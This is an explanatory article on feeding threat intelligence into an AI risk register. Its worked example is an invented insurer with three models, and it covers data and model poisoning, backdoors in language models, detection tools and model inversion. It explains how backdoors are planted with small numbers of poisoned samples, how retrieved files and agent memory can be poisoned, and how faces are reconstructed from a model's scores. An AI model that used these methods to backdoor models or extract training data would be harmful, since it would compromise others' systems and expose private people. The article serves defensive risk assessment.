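# Using threat intelligence to keep an AI risk register: data poisoning, model inversion and related attacks

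## What threat intelligence, risk registers and attacks on models are

A risk register is an organisation's list of what could go wrong, with an estimate of how likely and how harmful each event would be and the name of the person responsible for it. Threat intelligence is collected and analysed information about attackers, their methods and the weaknesses they use. Security teams use it to keep risk registers up to date. For example, if an organisation reads a report that criminals are exploiting a flaw in the mail server it runs, someone raises the likelihood of an attack on that server in the register.

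Machine-learning models complicate this routine because most threat intelligence describes attacks on software and networks. An attacker can tamper with the data a model learns from (data poisoning), or query a finished model until its answers reveal something about the people in that data (model inversion). Neither attack needs a software flaw in the ordinary sense.

### The risk register

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, publishes guidance on keeping a risk register for computer security and reporting its contents to senior management. The core document, *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), is a December 2025 revision that replaced a version from October 2020. It uses the White House budget office's definition of a risk register, "a repository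 of risk information including the data understood about risks over time".

The template has twelve columns. One row in the sample register describes the risk that somebody loses a portable workstation holding digital designs, for example by leaving it in a taxi. The row also gives an identifier, a priority (second of five) and a category that lets managers group the risk with similar ones. The likelihood is estimated at 0.8 and the impact at 0.7, which multiply to an exposure rating of 56%, or "moderate". The remaining columns give the type of response (mitigate), its cost ($275,000), a description of it (encrypt the disks, track the devices, back up the designs), an owner and a status. Besides mitigating a risk, an organisation can accept it, transfer part of it (usually to an insurer), or avoid it by giving up the activity.

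Likelihood is the estimated probability that the event happens, and it means little without a stated period. Quinn and colleagues ask for one time frame throughout a register, so that nobody compares a risk per year with a risk per decade. Impact is the harm the event would cause, including secondary losses such as customers who leave afterwards. When impact is measured in money, exposure is the loss times the probability, so a 5% chance per year of losing $2 million is an exposure of $100,000 a year. The 56% in the sample row is a probability times a score rather than an amount of money, so it is useful mainly for ranking rows against each other.

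Inherent risk is the risk that would exist if management had done nothing about it. Most organisations have already done something, so Quinn and colleagues mostly work with "current risk", which accounts for the steps already taken. Residual risk is what remains after the response. In the workstation example, disk encryption lowers the impact of a loss, because the finder gets the hardware but not the designs, though it doesn't change the chance that somebody leaves the machine in a taxi.

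Under the same guidance, practitioners should consider planned controls as well as existing ones, but an organisation that treats next year's safeguards as already in place will understate its current risk. It is safer to define residual risk as the risk that remains with existing controls, and to record any figure that assumes planned controls separately as a target.

The description column probably takes the most work. A manager's statement that "I'm worried about floods" is too vague to estimate. Quinn and colleagues would rewrite it as what they call a risk scenario, in which a hurricane's storm surge floods the data centre, damages critical file servers and costs the company revenue. For deliberate attacks, a good scenario names one attacker, one route, one system and one consequence.

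### Threat intelligence

NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), a companion document, builds each scenario from four inputs: the asset and its value, the threat, the vulnerability or other condition that lets the threat succeed, and the consequence. Outside intelligence helps mainly with the threat and the vulnerability. NIST gives the example of WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware outbreak. Analysts could describe the source (in NIST's account, a capable criminal group after money), what the attackers meant to do to their victims' data, and the flaw they used (CVE-2017-0144). Each organisation still had to find out which of its own machines had the flaw and how much a day without them would cost.

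Practitioners commonly sort threat intelligence into three levels by who acts on it. Strategic intelligence is for the people who set budgets and policy. An example is a yearly assessment that organised fraud rings are turning from stolen payment cards to insurance claims. Operational intelligence describes how a particular group or campaign works, for example by uploading altered models to a public model-sharing site under names that resemble those of known publishers. Technical intelligence is detail that a machine can check, such as the digital fingerprint of one of those altered files.

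A few terms recur in all such material:

- An indicator of compromise is an observable trace of an attack, such as a file hash (the fingerprint just mentioned) or an IP address.
- A technique is a described way in which attackers reach a goal, with an identifier in a catalogue such as MITRE ATLAS, which covers attacks on AI systems.
- A feed is a regularly updated stream of threat intelligence, read by people or by machines.
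- STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a standard format for writing indicators, techniques and similar facts so that another organisation's software can read them.
- TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) is a protocol for sending and fetching such records between computers.

The automation is mainly for speed. The US government's free indicator-sharing service, which NIST describes, puts a server at each participant's site, and a malicious address that one member spots can be sent to all the others. Sharing helps because attackers reuse their tools, so an address or file used against one victim is likely to be used against the next.

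That assumption is weaker for attacks on models. A false insurance claim written to mislead one company's fraud model may never appear anywhere else. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a literature review from Orange Innovation Poland, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) say that traditional threat intelligence is a solid foundation for collecting and analysing information but was not designed for risks specific to AI. They argue that the field needs new kinds of indicator in addition to those it already exchanges.

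### How a model gets built, and where an attacker can reach it

Consider an insurer with three models. The company is invented, and so are all the numbers attached to it.

Model A is a classifier that flags claims as possibly fraudulent. Every week the insurer adds 50,000 new claims, drops the oldest 50,000, and retrains the model on the last 52 weeks of claims, 2.6 million in total. Model B is a login that matches faces against 20,000 enrolled people and returns a confidence score with each attempt. Model C is an assistant that answers questions in text. The insurer built it on an open-weight language model (one whose parameters anybody can download) and fine-tuned it, or trained it a little further, on 100,000 of its own support tickets. The assistant also retrieves documents from a shared folder to answer each question.

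*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on models, divides the life of a predictive model into a training stage and a deployment stage. Model A is trained on past claims, each labelled fraudulent or honest. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to minimize a chosen measure of error. The insurer tests the result before relying on it. In deployment, the model receives new claims without labels and returns a prediction for each. Each such request is called a query.

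Weekly retraining makes the two stages overlap. A claim that Model A scores this week can be one of its training examples next week, so a fraudster can query the model and add slightly to its training data by filing a single claim. Each claim stays in the training window for 52 rounds of training, though a whole week's claims make up only 1.9% of the window.

An attacker might insert or change training examples, with or without control over their labels. For example, claimants write their own insurance claims, but the insurer's staff decide which ones to mark as fraud. Someone with deeper access, or a dishonest supplier, could change the model's parameters directly or alter the training code, including the open-source libraries it calls. After deployment, the attacker can manipulate the inputs, or send queries and study the answers. The ability to send queries is the easiest to obtain, since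 it may require only an ordinary user's access.

| Model | Where outside material enters | Who can query it |
|---|---|---|
| A, fraud classifier | New claims, every week | Claimants, indirectly: they file a claim and see what happens to it |
| B, face login | Photographs taken at enrolment | Anyone who can reach the login, with a score returned each time |
| C, assistant | The downloaded parameters; customers' words in the tickets; files in the shared folder | Anyone with access to the assistant |

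An attack depends on what the attacker knows as well as what they can access. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack "black-box" when the attacker knows little or nothing about the system beyond what queries reveal, and "white-box" when the attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's design. Attacks in between are "gray-box". An outsider attacking Model A would most likely be working black-box. An attack on Model C would be gray-box, because the base model is public but the fine-tuning and the contents of the folder remain unknown. The attacker can download the same base parameters and practice on them unseen before touching the insurer's copy.

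### What attackers want from a model

NIST's taxonomy separates predictive AI, which sorts inputs into classes or estimates values, from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Models A and B are predictive and Model C is generative. The categories overlap somewhat, since people also use generative models for predictive jobs such as judging the sentiment of a text. Vassilev and colleagues noted in March 2025 that predictive systems still made up most industrial applications, so an inventory that lists only chatbots will probably miss many systems.

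In the taxonomy, attackers of both kinds of system aim to violate availability, integrity or privacy. An availability attack keeps other people from using the system promptly and reliably. For example, enough corrupted claims could make Model A flag honest customers so often that the investigators stop using it. In an integrity attack, the model keeps running but gives the answer the attacker wants, such as passing one fraud ring's claims as honest. Attackers can do this by poisoning the training data beforehand or by disguising the claim itself at deployment, which is called evasion. Privacy violations include leaks about the training data, such as the faces Model B was trained on or the customers in Model C's tickets. They also include theft of the model's parameters or design, which an ordinary security team would file under confidentiality.

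The taxonomy lists a fourth goal, misuse, for generative systems only. A misuse attack gets around the restrictions that developers build into a model to prevent harmful use. Someone who gets Model C to write material that its safeguards should block has misused it without corrupting any data or learning any secret.

Alongside these goals, the taxonomy's index lists supply-chain attacks, such as a tampered model from a supplier. A supply-chain attack is a route that an attacker could use towards several of the goals. A register entry for "supply-chain attack on Model C" is therefore about as hard to estimate as one for "floods", because it leaves out what the attacker does after getting in.

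### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

The phrase "AI threat" covers both attacks that use AI as a tool and attacks that target a model. The victim of the first kind may own no models at all. Krawczyk and colleagues cover both kinds in one short section of their review. They describe criminals who use AI to automate the production of malware, write targeted phishing messages, fake voices and video, and tune denial-of-service attacks, as well as attackers who deceive AI systems with crafted inputs or poison their training data.

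By default, a register for AI systems should include only attacks on those systems. Better-written phishing emails are still phishing, which the insurer should already have in its general security register. News of them might justify raising the likelihood there, but copying the entry into the AI register would count the same risk twice. It would also pull attention towards whatever has been in the headlines, which NIST calls availability bias and lists among the biases to guard against.

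The default has exceptions, which depend on what the attacker is targeting. A faked video call that persuades an accounts clerk to send money uses AI but targets a person, so it stays out of the AI register. A generated face held up to the camera to get past Model B uses AI to attack an AI system, so it goes in, as does a batch of machine-written claims meant to shift what Model A learns. Vassilev and colleagues leave conventional attacks on the platforms that models run on to traditional taxonomies. If someone uses a stolen password to copy Model B's files from a server, the weakness is an ordinary one and the general register can hold it, preferably with a cross-reference so that Model B's owner knows about it.

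### The decision NIST leaves open

The taxonomy gives the insurer names for attacks and describes what each one requires, but it doesn't advise on what to do about them. In section 4.2.5, Vassilev and colleagues write that it "deliberately leaves aside" how organisations can decide on developing and using AI systems, given the growing variety of attacks and the limits of the available defences. They also decline to recommend how much risk to tolerate because, they say, this depends too heavily on the application. That seems fair, since a face-matching error has different consequences at a photo-sharing site than at an insurer's login.

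They add that many defences against these attacks are empirical, meaning that people use them because they seem to work, without proof that they do, and a new attack may defeat them. An organisation that installs such a defence therefore cannot record the residual risk as zero. They still consider it worthwhile to test a model before release, because testing can close off many routes and make an attack require more effort than some attackers will make.

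The register has to supply the missing decision about how to respond to each risk. NIST's register guidance allows for this, since it lists AI among the technology risks that the same kind of register can hold. For example, the insurer can learn from the taxonomy that privacy attacks may need only query access. It then has to decide whether to remove Model B's confidence score, limit the number of attempts, or leave the login as it is and accept the risk. That decision depends on who would bother to attack the model, how often they would succeed and what a leak would cost, and a named person at the insurer has to take responsibility for it.

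## How to model the threat of data and model poisoning

A threat model describes who might attack a system, their goal, and the access, knowledge and resources they would have. For poisoning, access is the main question, because the attacker has to change the training data, the model or something the model reads. Vassilev and colleagues trace the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers fed misleading traffic to a program that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. The term "poisoning" now covers several attacks that require different kinds of access and leave different signs.

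| Kind | What the attacker must control | When | What the victim sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | Many training examples, often with their labels | Before or during training | Accuracy falls on all kinds of input |
| Targeted poisoning | Some training examples that resemble the chosen cases | Before or during training | Normal test scores, wrong answers on the chosen cases |
| Backdoor poisoning | Training examples that contain a trigger, and later an input | During training, then again in use | Normal behaviour until the trigger appears |
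| Model poisoning in federated learning | One or more of the parties that train together | During joint training | Lower accuracy, or a backdoor |
| Model poisoning by a supplier | The model or its training code | Before delivery | Usually nothing until the trigger appears |
| Poisoned documents or memory | A file or note that the model looks up | Any time after release | False answers to certain questions |

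### Poisoned training data

An availability attack makes a model worse at everything. In an early demonstration, researchers added spam containing long runs of words from legitimate email to a spam filter's training data, and the filter began to block legitimate email. Label flipping is a simpler method, in which the attacker inserts examples with the wrong label, though Vassilev and colleagues note that the attacker may need to control a large percentage of the training set. Availability attacks are usually easy to notice, because the model does badly on ordinary tests.

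A targeted attack changes the model's answer on a few chosen cases and leaves its test scores mostly unchanged. An attacker who controls the labels can insert several mislabeled examples. Claimants at the insurer can't do this because staff set the labels. Researchers call it clean-label poisoning when the attacker supplies the examples and somebody else labels them. Vassilev and colleagues consider this a realistic threat model and give the example of malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a shared analysis service and antivirus products supply the labels.

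Subpopulation poisoning probably fits insurance better. It targets every case in a group, such as windscreen claims from one region. Researchers have shown it on tabular data (rows and columns, like claims records) as well as on text and images. The attack needs few poisoned records, in proportion to the size of the group. On tabular data, however, the researchers flipped labels, which a claimant can only do by getting a false claim past the investigators.

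In a backdoor attack, the model misbehaves only when its input contains a trigger. The first such attack on image classifiers, in 2017, added a small patch to some of the training pictures and changed their labels to a class the attacker chose. The classifier then put any picture with the patch in that class. Later attacks on face recognition used sunglasses and earrings as triggers, which matters for Model B, the insurer's face login. The attacker needs access twice, first to plant the backdoor and then to present the trigger. Clean-label backdoors, which leave the training labels correct, typically take more poisoned examples than backdoors that change the labels.

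### Poisoned models and documents

Model poisoning changes a model's parameters directly, or the updates that form them. Most of the research concerns federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. Each trains on its own records and sends updates to a server, which combines them. If the insurer trained a fraud model with ten competitors in this way, one compromised member could send a false update. According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker usually has to control a large percentage of the members to ruin the shared model's accuracy. Planting a backdoor may take fewer, but most such backdoors fade if the compromised members stop taking part regularly.

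A supplier can poison a model before the customer receives it. Model C, the insurer's assistant, is built on a downloaded language model, and Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning by the customer and additional safety training. The insurer therefore can't rely on fine-tuning with its own support tickets to remove a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes such backdoors from malicious code in a model file, which runs when somebody loads the file and which ordinary malware scanners can look for.

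An attacker can poison retrieved documents without access to training. If someone saves a file with a false refund policy in the shared folder that Model C searches, the assistant may repeat the policy to customers, even though its parameters haven't changed. The file could also contain instructions to the assistant, which Vassilev and colleagues classify separately as indirect prompt injection. Agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, have a similar weakness if they save notes for later sessions. A false note that an attacker plants in one conversation can affect another weeks later.

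One poisoned document may be enough if the search ranks it highly for the targeted question, so poison counts from training experiments don't apply here. Repair is also simpler, because once someone finds the file, the owner can delete it without retraining anything. A threat model for this route should list everyone who can write to the folder.

### The near-constant-number experiment

Earlier studies of poisoning during pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model) assumed that the attacker controls some percentage of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion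 and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data, and repeated every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

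Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a short trigger string, then random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared in its prompt, and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured this effect with perplexity, a number that rises as text becomes less predictable. Text was noticeably degraded once perplexity had increased by 50. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size showed increases of more than 200 by the end of training, while poisoning with 100 documents failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

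The team then tried to teach another behaviour to Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, by resuming its pretraining from a halfway point. The model was supposed to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger of three Latin words. The attack was similarly successful with shares of poison between 0.1% and 5%, once the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples. The main exception was that the attack needed more poisoned examples when they were packed densely into the batches that a model processes together. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate learning steps on poisoned data, but they haven't confirmed this.

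Continued training on clean data weakened the German backdoor slowly, over at least 1,700 steps. The speed depended on how the researchers had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data. They compared only three mixtures and declined to generalize from them.

The number of poisoned samples mattered in fine-tuning as well. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success. They also poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, using the switch to German. The attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

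For those runs the team fitted a formula, in which *n* is the size of the dataset and *k* the number of poisoned samples:

success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*k*)

The formula depends so weakly on *n* that going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds only about five to the number of poisoned samples needed for any given success rate. It is more useful for showing this relationship than for estimating exact counts. It predicts 80% success at 32 to 37 poisoned samples, but the actual runs needed 50 to 90, perhaps because the published coefficients are rounded. Souly and colleagues also warn that small changes to the data could produce a different equation.

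The number of poisoned samples needed depended more on training settings than on the size of the dataset. When the researchers lowered the learning rate (how far the parameters move at each step) to a sixteenth, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. The order of the data also mattered, because if all the poisoned samples came at the start of fine-tuning, enough clean data afterwards brought the success rate to nearly zero.

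Alignment training, which teaches a model how it should behave, also removed much of the effect. Souly and colleagues simulated this training with German questions answered in English. Between 50 and 100 such examples weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo considerably, and 100 or more cut its success rate to below 30%. The backdoor in Pythia almost disappeared. But the examples targeted the exact behaviour the researchers had planted, and a real defender wouldn't know which behaviour to correct.

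The study tested simple behaviours, so it doesn't show whether a more complex one, such as an agent taking harmful actions in certain situations, would require more poison. It also didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the full post-training that a commercial model goes through, and it states that it hasn't shown a successful attack from end to end.

### Why the number of documents matters more than the share

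In the 2025 experiment, 250 documents were enough to poison both the 600-million-parameter model and the 13-billion-parameter one. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the training data in a 2024 study of pretraining poisoning. If an attacker needed that share, poisoning would take about 7,100 documents for the smaller model and about 155,000 for the larger, at the 2025 experiment's average of 1,680 tokens per document. Large models would then be safer, because few attackers can place that much text.

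A larger training set therefore offers less protection than its size suggests, and it gives an attacker more places to insert something. Poisoning a large share of the data may have been feasible too. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which Souly and colleagues convert to about 0.27% of a typical pretraining dataset. But far more people could insert 250 documents than could tamper with Wikipedia on that scale. Threat modelers can then ask whether a particular attacker could get a few hundred documents into the data and past its filters.

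Later experiments mostly support the finding that a small number of poisoned samples can plant a backdoor during fine-tuning. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) reports over 97% success with 100 poisoned samples on GPT-4o and its smaller version through the official fine-tuning service, and 47% with 10. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied adapters, small sets of extra parameters trained on top of an existing model. A reliable backdoor took 23 poisoned samples on a 1.5-billion-parameter base model and 15 on a 7-billion-parameter one, so the larger model was easier to poison. The evidence for the larger model is thin, with three runs at 15 samples and one run at each of the highest counts.

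An attack's success also depends on which poisoned examples the attacker uses, not only on how many. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) varied the choice of poisoned examples while keeping their number, the model and the clean data fixed. The attack's success ranged from 3% to 80%. Some poisoned examples repeat each other's effect and others reinforce it, so an attacker who tests many combinations can do much better than one who picks at random. Most evaluations use randomly chosen examples, so a defender who relies on them may underestimate a careful attacker.

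*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the most direct criticism, which is about scope. It accepts the 250-document result but points out that the planted behaviour was gibberish and that the largest model was far smaller than frontier systems. It therefore treats the result as making poisoning of training data more plausible, but not as proof that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. This seems right, and a register entry that cites the experiment should state the planted behaviour as well as the number of documents.

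### Is poisoning hard to mount?

In March 2025, seven months before that experiment, Vassilev and colleagues wrote that poisoning attacks are difficult to mount in practice because they require control over the training process. They acknowledged in the same document that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets used in training. In slides from that spring, *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, Vassilev (2025) was blunter, writing "Large-scale poisoning is feasible!" and describing failures from poisoning about 0.001% of the data.

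Both judgements can be right if they apply to different systems. An outsider would find it hard to poison a model that a company trains once on private, checked records. Most of that difficulty disappears when a system learns from what the public submits, as it did in the three real cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe.

In 2016, Microsoft released a Twitter chatbot called Tay that updated itself from its conversations. Users poisoned it so quickly that Microsoft took it down within 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail in several large campaigns to mislead its spam filter, so that later malicious messages would get through. A third case, which Vassilev and colleagues take from MITRE ATLAS, involved VirusTotal, a service where people submit suspicious files for analysis. Somebody uploaded many similar but not identical samples from one ransomware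 family, which caused that family to be misclassified.

In all three cases, the attackers acted after the system's release and relied on it still learning. None of them had to break into a training system. These accounts are good evidence about the access attackers need, but they don't show how often such attempts fail.

Model A, the insurer's fraud classifier, belongs in the same group because any policyholder can file a claim that later becomes training data. An attacker would still need a policy and some paperwork for every false claim, and a fraud ring can neither set the labels nor query the model directly. But people who commit insurance fraud already face these obstacles. "Difficult to mount" is therefore a poor default for Model A, though it may suit a model trained on closed records.

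### Defences and their limits

Provenance checks record where data and models came from. A publisher lists a cryptographic hash for each file, and the customer confirms that the download matches it. This catches a file that somebody swapped or altered after the publisher computed the hash, including web data from a domain that has since changed owners. It doesn't help if the file was poisoned before then. It also does little for Model A, because a false claim is still a genuine record of what the claimant wrote.

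Data sanitisation means trying to remove poisoned examples before training. One early method excludes any example that lowers the model's accuracy when added, and others look for statistical outliers. These methods need a measurable difference between poisoned and honest data. Gibberish is easy to spot, but a well-written false claim may look like thousands of honest ones. According to Vassilev's slides, it is impossible to tell poisoned and honest data apart when their distributions overlap. Sanitisation also works better when a fairly large share of the data is poisoned, so an attacker who uses less poison is more likely to go undetected but has less effect on the model.

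Poisoned records are also hard to filter out because they are rare. Suppose a filter catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. With 1,000 false claims among 2.6 million records, it would flag 900 false claims and about 26,000 honest ones. Only about one flagged record in thirty would be poisoned, and removing every flagged record might delete the unusual claims that a fraud model needs to learn from.

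In joint training, the server can use robust aggregation to discount updates that look unlike the rest. Vassilev and colleagues warn that motivated attackers can shape their updates to stay within the accepted range.

Certified defences offer a mathematical guarantee that holds up to a stated amount of poison. In one design, the defender splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. A poisoned record can affect only the model trained on its part. For example, if 101 models vote 80 to 21 that a claim is honest, an attacker must change 30 votes to reverse the result, so 29 poisoned records aren't enough. A thousand false claims could reach all 101 parts, in which case the guarantee would no longer apply. Using more parts raises the limit but leaves each model with less data to learn from.

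Other methods examine the finished model. Trigger reconstruction searches for an input pattern that reliably produces the wrong answer, and model inspection compares a model's internal workings with those of clean models. Most of these methods were designed for image classifiers and fixed trigger patterns. One inspection method requires the defender to train thousands of comparison models, which few insurers would attempt.

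Language models have so many possible triggers that a direct search is impractical. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft paper by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), describes a scanner that narrows the search. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned training data, so the scanner first prompts the model in a way that makes it repeat training examples, and collects 510 outputs. It looks for strings that keep recurring and tests them as possible triggers, measuring how each one changes the model's attention and output. It then checks whether any of the ten best candidates clearly alters the model's behaviour.

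The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that had a fixed-output backdoor and five of the six that wrote insecure code when triggered. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%. It requires the model's files, which the insurer has for Model C but wouldn't have for a model hosted by a vendor. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that they tested mainly fixed triggers and that an attacker could make a backdoor harder to find by training it to ignore near-matches to its trigger.

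Attackers can use triggers other than a fixed phrase. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a shift in research from odd-looking strings, which can stand out in context, towards triggers that depend on meaning and read naturally. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used the length of the prompt as the trigger, which a search for suspicious text cannot find, and reached about 91% success with 90 poisoned samples.

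Research on inspecting language models has produced clues more often than verdicts:

- *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) turned up words close to the real trigger of a known backdoored model, but none of them set the backdoor off.
- *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, whose developers had planted a harmless trigger that switches it from English to French. Tests of the model's internal state still indicated English until late in the process, so a defence that looked for French there would miss the backdoor.
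- *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly using internal features. The researchers already knew the trigger, however, and the features that detected it didn't necessarily control the behaviour.
- *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) tested its detector on a single model, with 40 responses. An organisation should ask for more than that before it lowers a residual risk.

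### The insurer's numbers

Suppose a fraud ring files 100 false claims a week for ten weeks. That makes 1,000 records out of 2.6 million, or 0.04%. Each claim is used in 52 rounds of training, so all 1,000 are present together for 43 rounds. Investigators will catch some of the claims, and each one they mark as fraud trains the model to do the opposite of what the ring wants. If they catch 300, the remaining 700 make up 0.03% of the records.

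A share that small probably won't spoil Model A's general accuracy, but it is much weaker evidence that a targeted attack would fail. If the ring concentrates on windscreen claims from one region, and the window holds only 3,000 honest claims of that kind, the ring's 700 surviving claims make up 19% of the group. The insurer should estimate the poisoned share of the group an attacker would target, as well as the share of the whole.

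The fact that 1,000 is more than 250 also doesn't show that the attack would work. Souly and colleagues poisoned language models, which learned to continue text in a certain way after a trigger. Model A sorts rows of claims data, and results for one type of model don't carry over to the other. The insurer could get better evidence by adding simulated false claims to a copy of the training data, retraining, and measuring how many fraudulent windscreen claims get through. It already retrains every week, so this test shouldn't be expensive.

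For Model C, 250 poisoned tickets out of 100,000 is 0.25%. The match with the 250 documents in the pretraining experiment is a coincidence, and the fine-tuning results are a closer comparison. In those, 50 to 90 poisoned samples among 100,000 were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German more than 80% of the time, so the small share is not reassuring. If the insurer doubled its collection to 200,000 tickets, the share would halve, but the risk might hardly change. Still, Model C uses a different base model, different data and different training settings, and an attacker would want a more harmful result than a switch to German. The comparison shows that 250 is a plausible number for an attack, but it can't be used to estimate the success rate.

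The more important difference is that the attacker in the fine-tuning experiments controlled both the question and the reply, while the insurer's customers write only the questions and its staff write the replies. A customer could put an odd phrase in 250 tickets, but if staff answered them correctly, the model would learn nothing useful to an attacker. Pairing the phrase with a harmful reply would take a dishonest employee, a contractor who prepares the data, or an intruder who can edit the file before training. Souly and colleagues mention infiltrated contractors as a possible route and say that its feasibility is less well studied. The risk scenario should name one of these people, since "a customer" would make the attack look easier than it is. Estimating how often anyone would try in a year requires separate evidence.

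### Facts to look for in intelligence reports

A report about poisoning is most useful to the insurer if it gives these details:

- **Access route.** The attacker may have submitted data as an ordinary user, edited a public source, compromised a supplier or worked inside the victim's organisation. The insurer can then check whether the same route exists for its own models.
- **Poison count.** The number of poisoned examples should come with the size of the dataset, the stage of training, the type of model and the way the attacker chose the examples. A percentage on its own is hard to compare with anything.
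- **Trigger.** A fixed phrase is something a scanner might find. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks in which fine-tuning a model sets off the backdoor, or in which the trigger consists of fragments spread across a conversation. The first kind would matter for Model C, because the insurer fine-tunes a model that somebody else trained.
- **Affected datasets and models.** Names, versions, dates and hashes let the insurer search its own inventory. A report that says only "a popular open model" gives it nothing to search for.
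- **Evidence of use.** Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, collected 93 threats to machine-learning systems of all kinds, and 55 of them came from research papers rather than incident databases. A laboratory demonstration shows that an attack can work under the conditions of the test. A confirmed victim, particularly one whose system learns from the same kind of submissions as Model A, is much stronger grounds for raising a likelihood.

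## How to model the threat of model inversion and other leaks of training data

Model inversion means using a model's outputs or parameters to reconstruct representative inputs or sensitive attributes of its training data. The term covers two rather different attacks, and reports often apply it to other leaks.

### The two original attacks

Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, attacked a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose depends partly on the patient's genes. The researchers fitted the model, a linear regression (a weighted sum of the patient's attributes), to the records of 2,644 patients. Their attacker knew a patient's stable dose and background, such as age, height and weight, and tried to infer which of three variants of the gene VKORC1 the patient carried.

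The attack runs the model once for each possibility. Suppose a patient takes 5 mg a day. For someone with the same background, the model recommends 7 mg with the first variant, 5.2 mg with the second and 3.5 mg with the third. The second variant fits best, unless it is so rare that one of the others is still more likely. In symbols, the attacker picks the variant *v* with the highest total:

score(*v*) = Σ π(*y*, *f*(*x*)) · ∏ *p*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ)

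The sum runs over every possible patient record *x* that has variant *v* and matches the known facts. The model recommends the dose *f*(*x*) for that record, and π is the probability that the true dose is *y* given that recommendation. The product accounts for how common each attribute is in the population.

The attack identified the VKORC1 variant with up to 58% accuracy, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common variant. For a second gene, CYP2C9, the attack was no more accurate than always guessing the most common variant, which was right about 75% of the time.

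A year later, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, started from a label instead. The attacker knows a name that a face-recognition model can return and searches for the face that belongs to it. In general form, the search is for the picture

*x*\* = argmax over *x* of [ log *p*(*y* | *x*) + λ · *q*(*x*) ]

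Here *p*(*y* | *x*) is the model's score for the name *y* given picture *x*, *q*(*x*) measures how plausible *x* is as a photograph, and λ sets how much plausibility counts.

The attacker might start from a blurred average face, which the model scores at 2% for the target's name. With a copy of the model, the attacker can calculate whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would raise that score. They change every pixel a little in the better direction, which perhaps raises the score to 3%. They then repeat the process with the new picture until the score stops rising.

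Without a copy of the model, the attacker has to try variations and compare scores. If λ is 1, a variation that raises the score from 2% to 3% is worth keeping when plausibility falls by only 0.1, because it adds 0.41 to the score's logarithm. Another variation raises the score from 2% to 4%, which adds 0.69, but it covers the face in speckle and lowers plausibility by 1, so the attacker discards it.

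The 2015 attack used simple denoising and sharpening to keep pictures plausible. In their survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024, since extended to work from 2026), Zhou, Zhu and colleagues explain that this fails on deep networks, where the search tends to end in pictures that score highly but show nothing a person would recognise. *The Secret Revealer* (2020) dealt with the problem by searching among the outputs of a generator, a model that turns lists of numbers into realistic faces. The attacker adjusts the numbers instead of the pixels, so nearly every candidate looks like a real person.

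Most later attacks on face models use a generator. *Defending Against Neural Network Model Inversion Attacks via Data Poisoning* (2024) argues that most of these attacks need a well-trained generator and a copy of the target model, which can be impractical and costly. A generator is now easier to obtain, since many of the attacks Zhou and colleagues describe use one that somebody else has already trained.

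Another approach is to train a second model to reverse the first. The attacker submits faces from the internet to the first model, records the scores, and trains the second model to turn scores back into faces. Each reconstruction then takes one step. The attacker doesn't need to know who is in the private data, only that it consists of faces.

### What a reconstruction reveals

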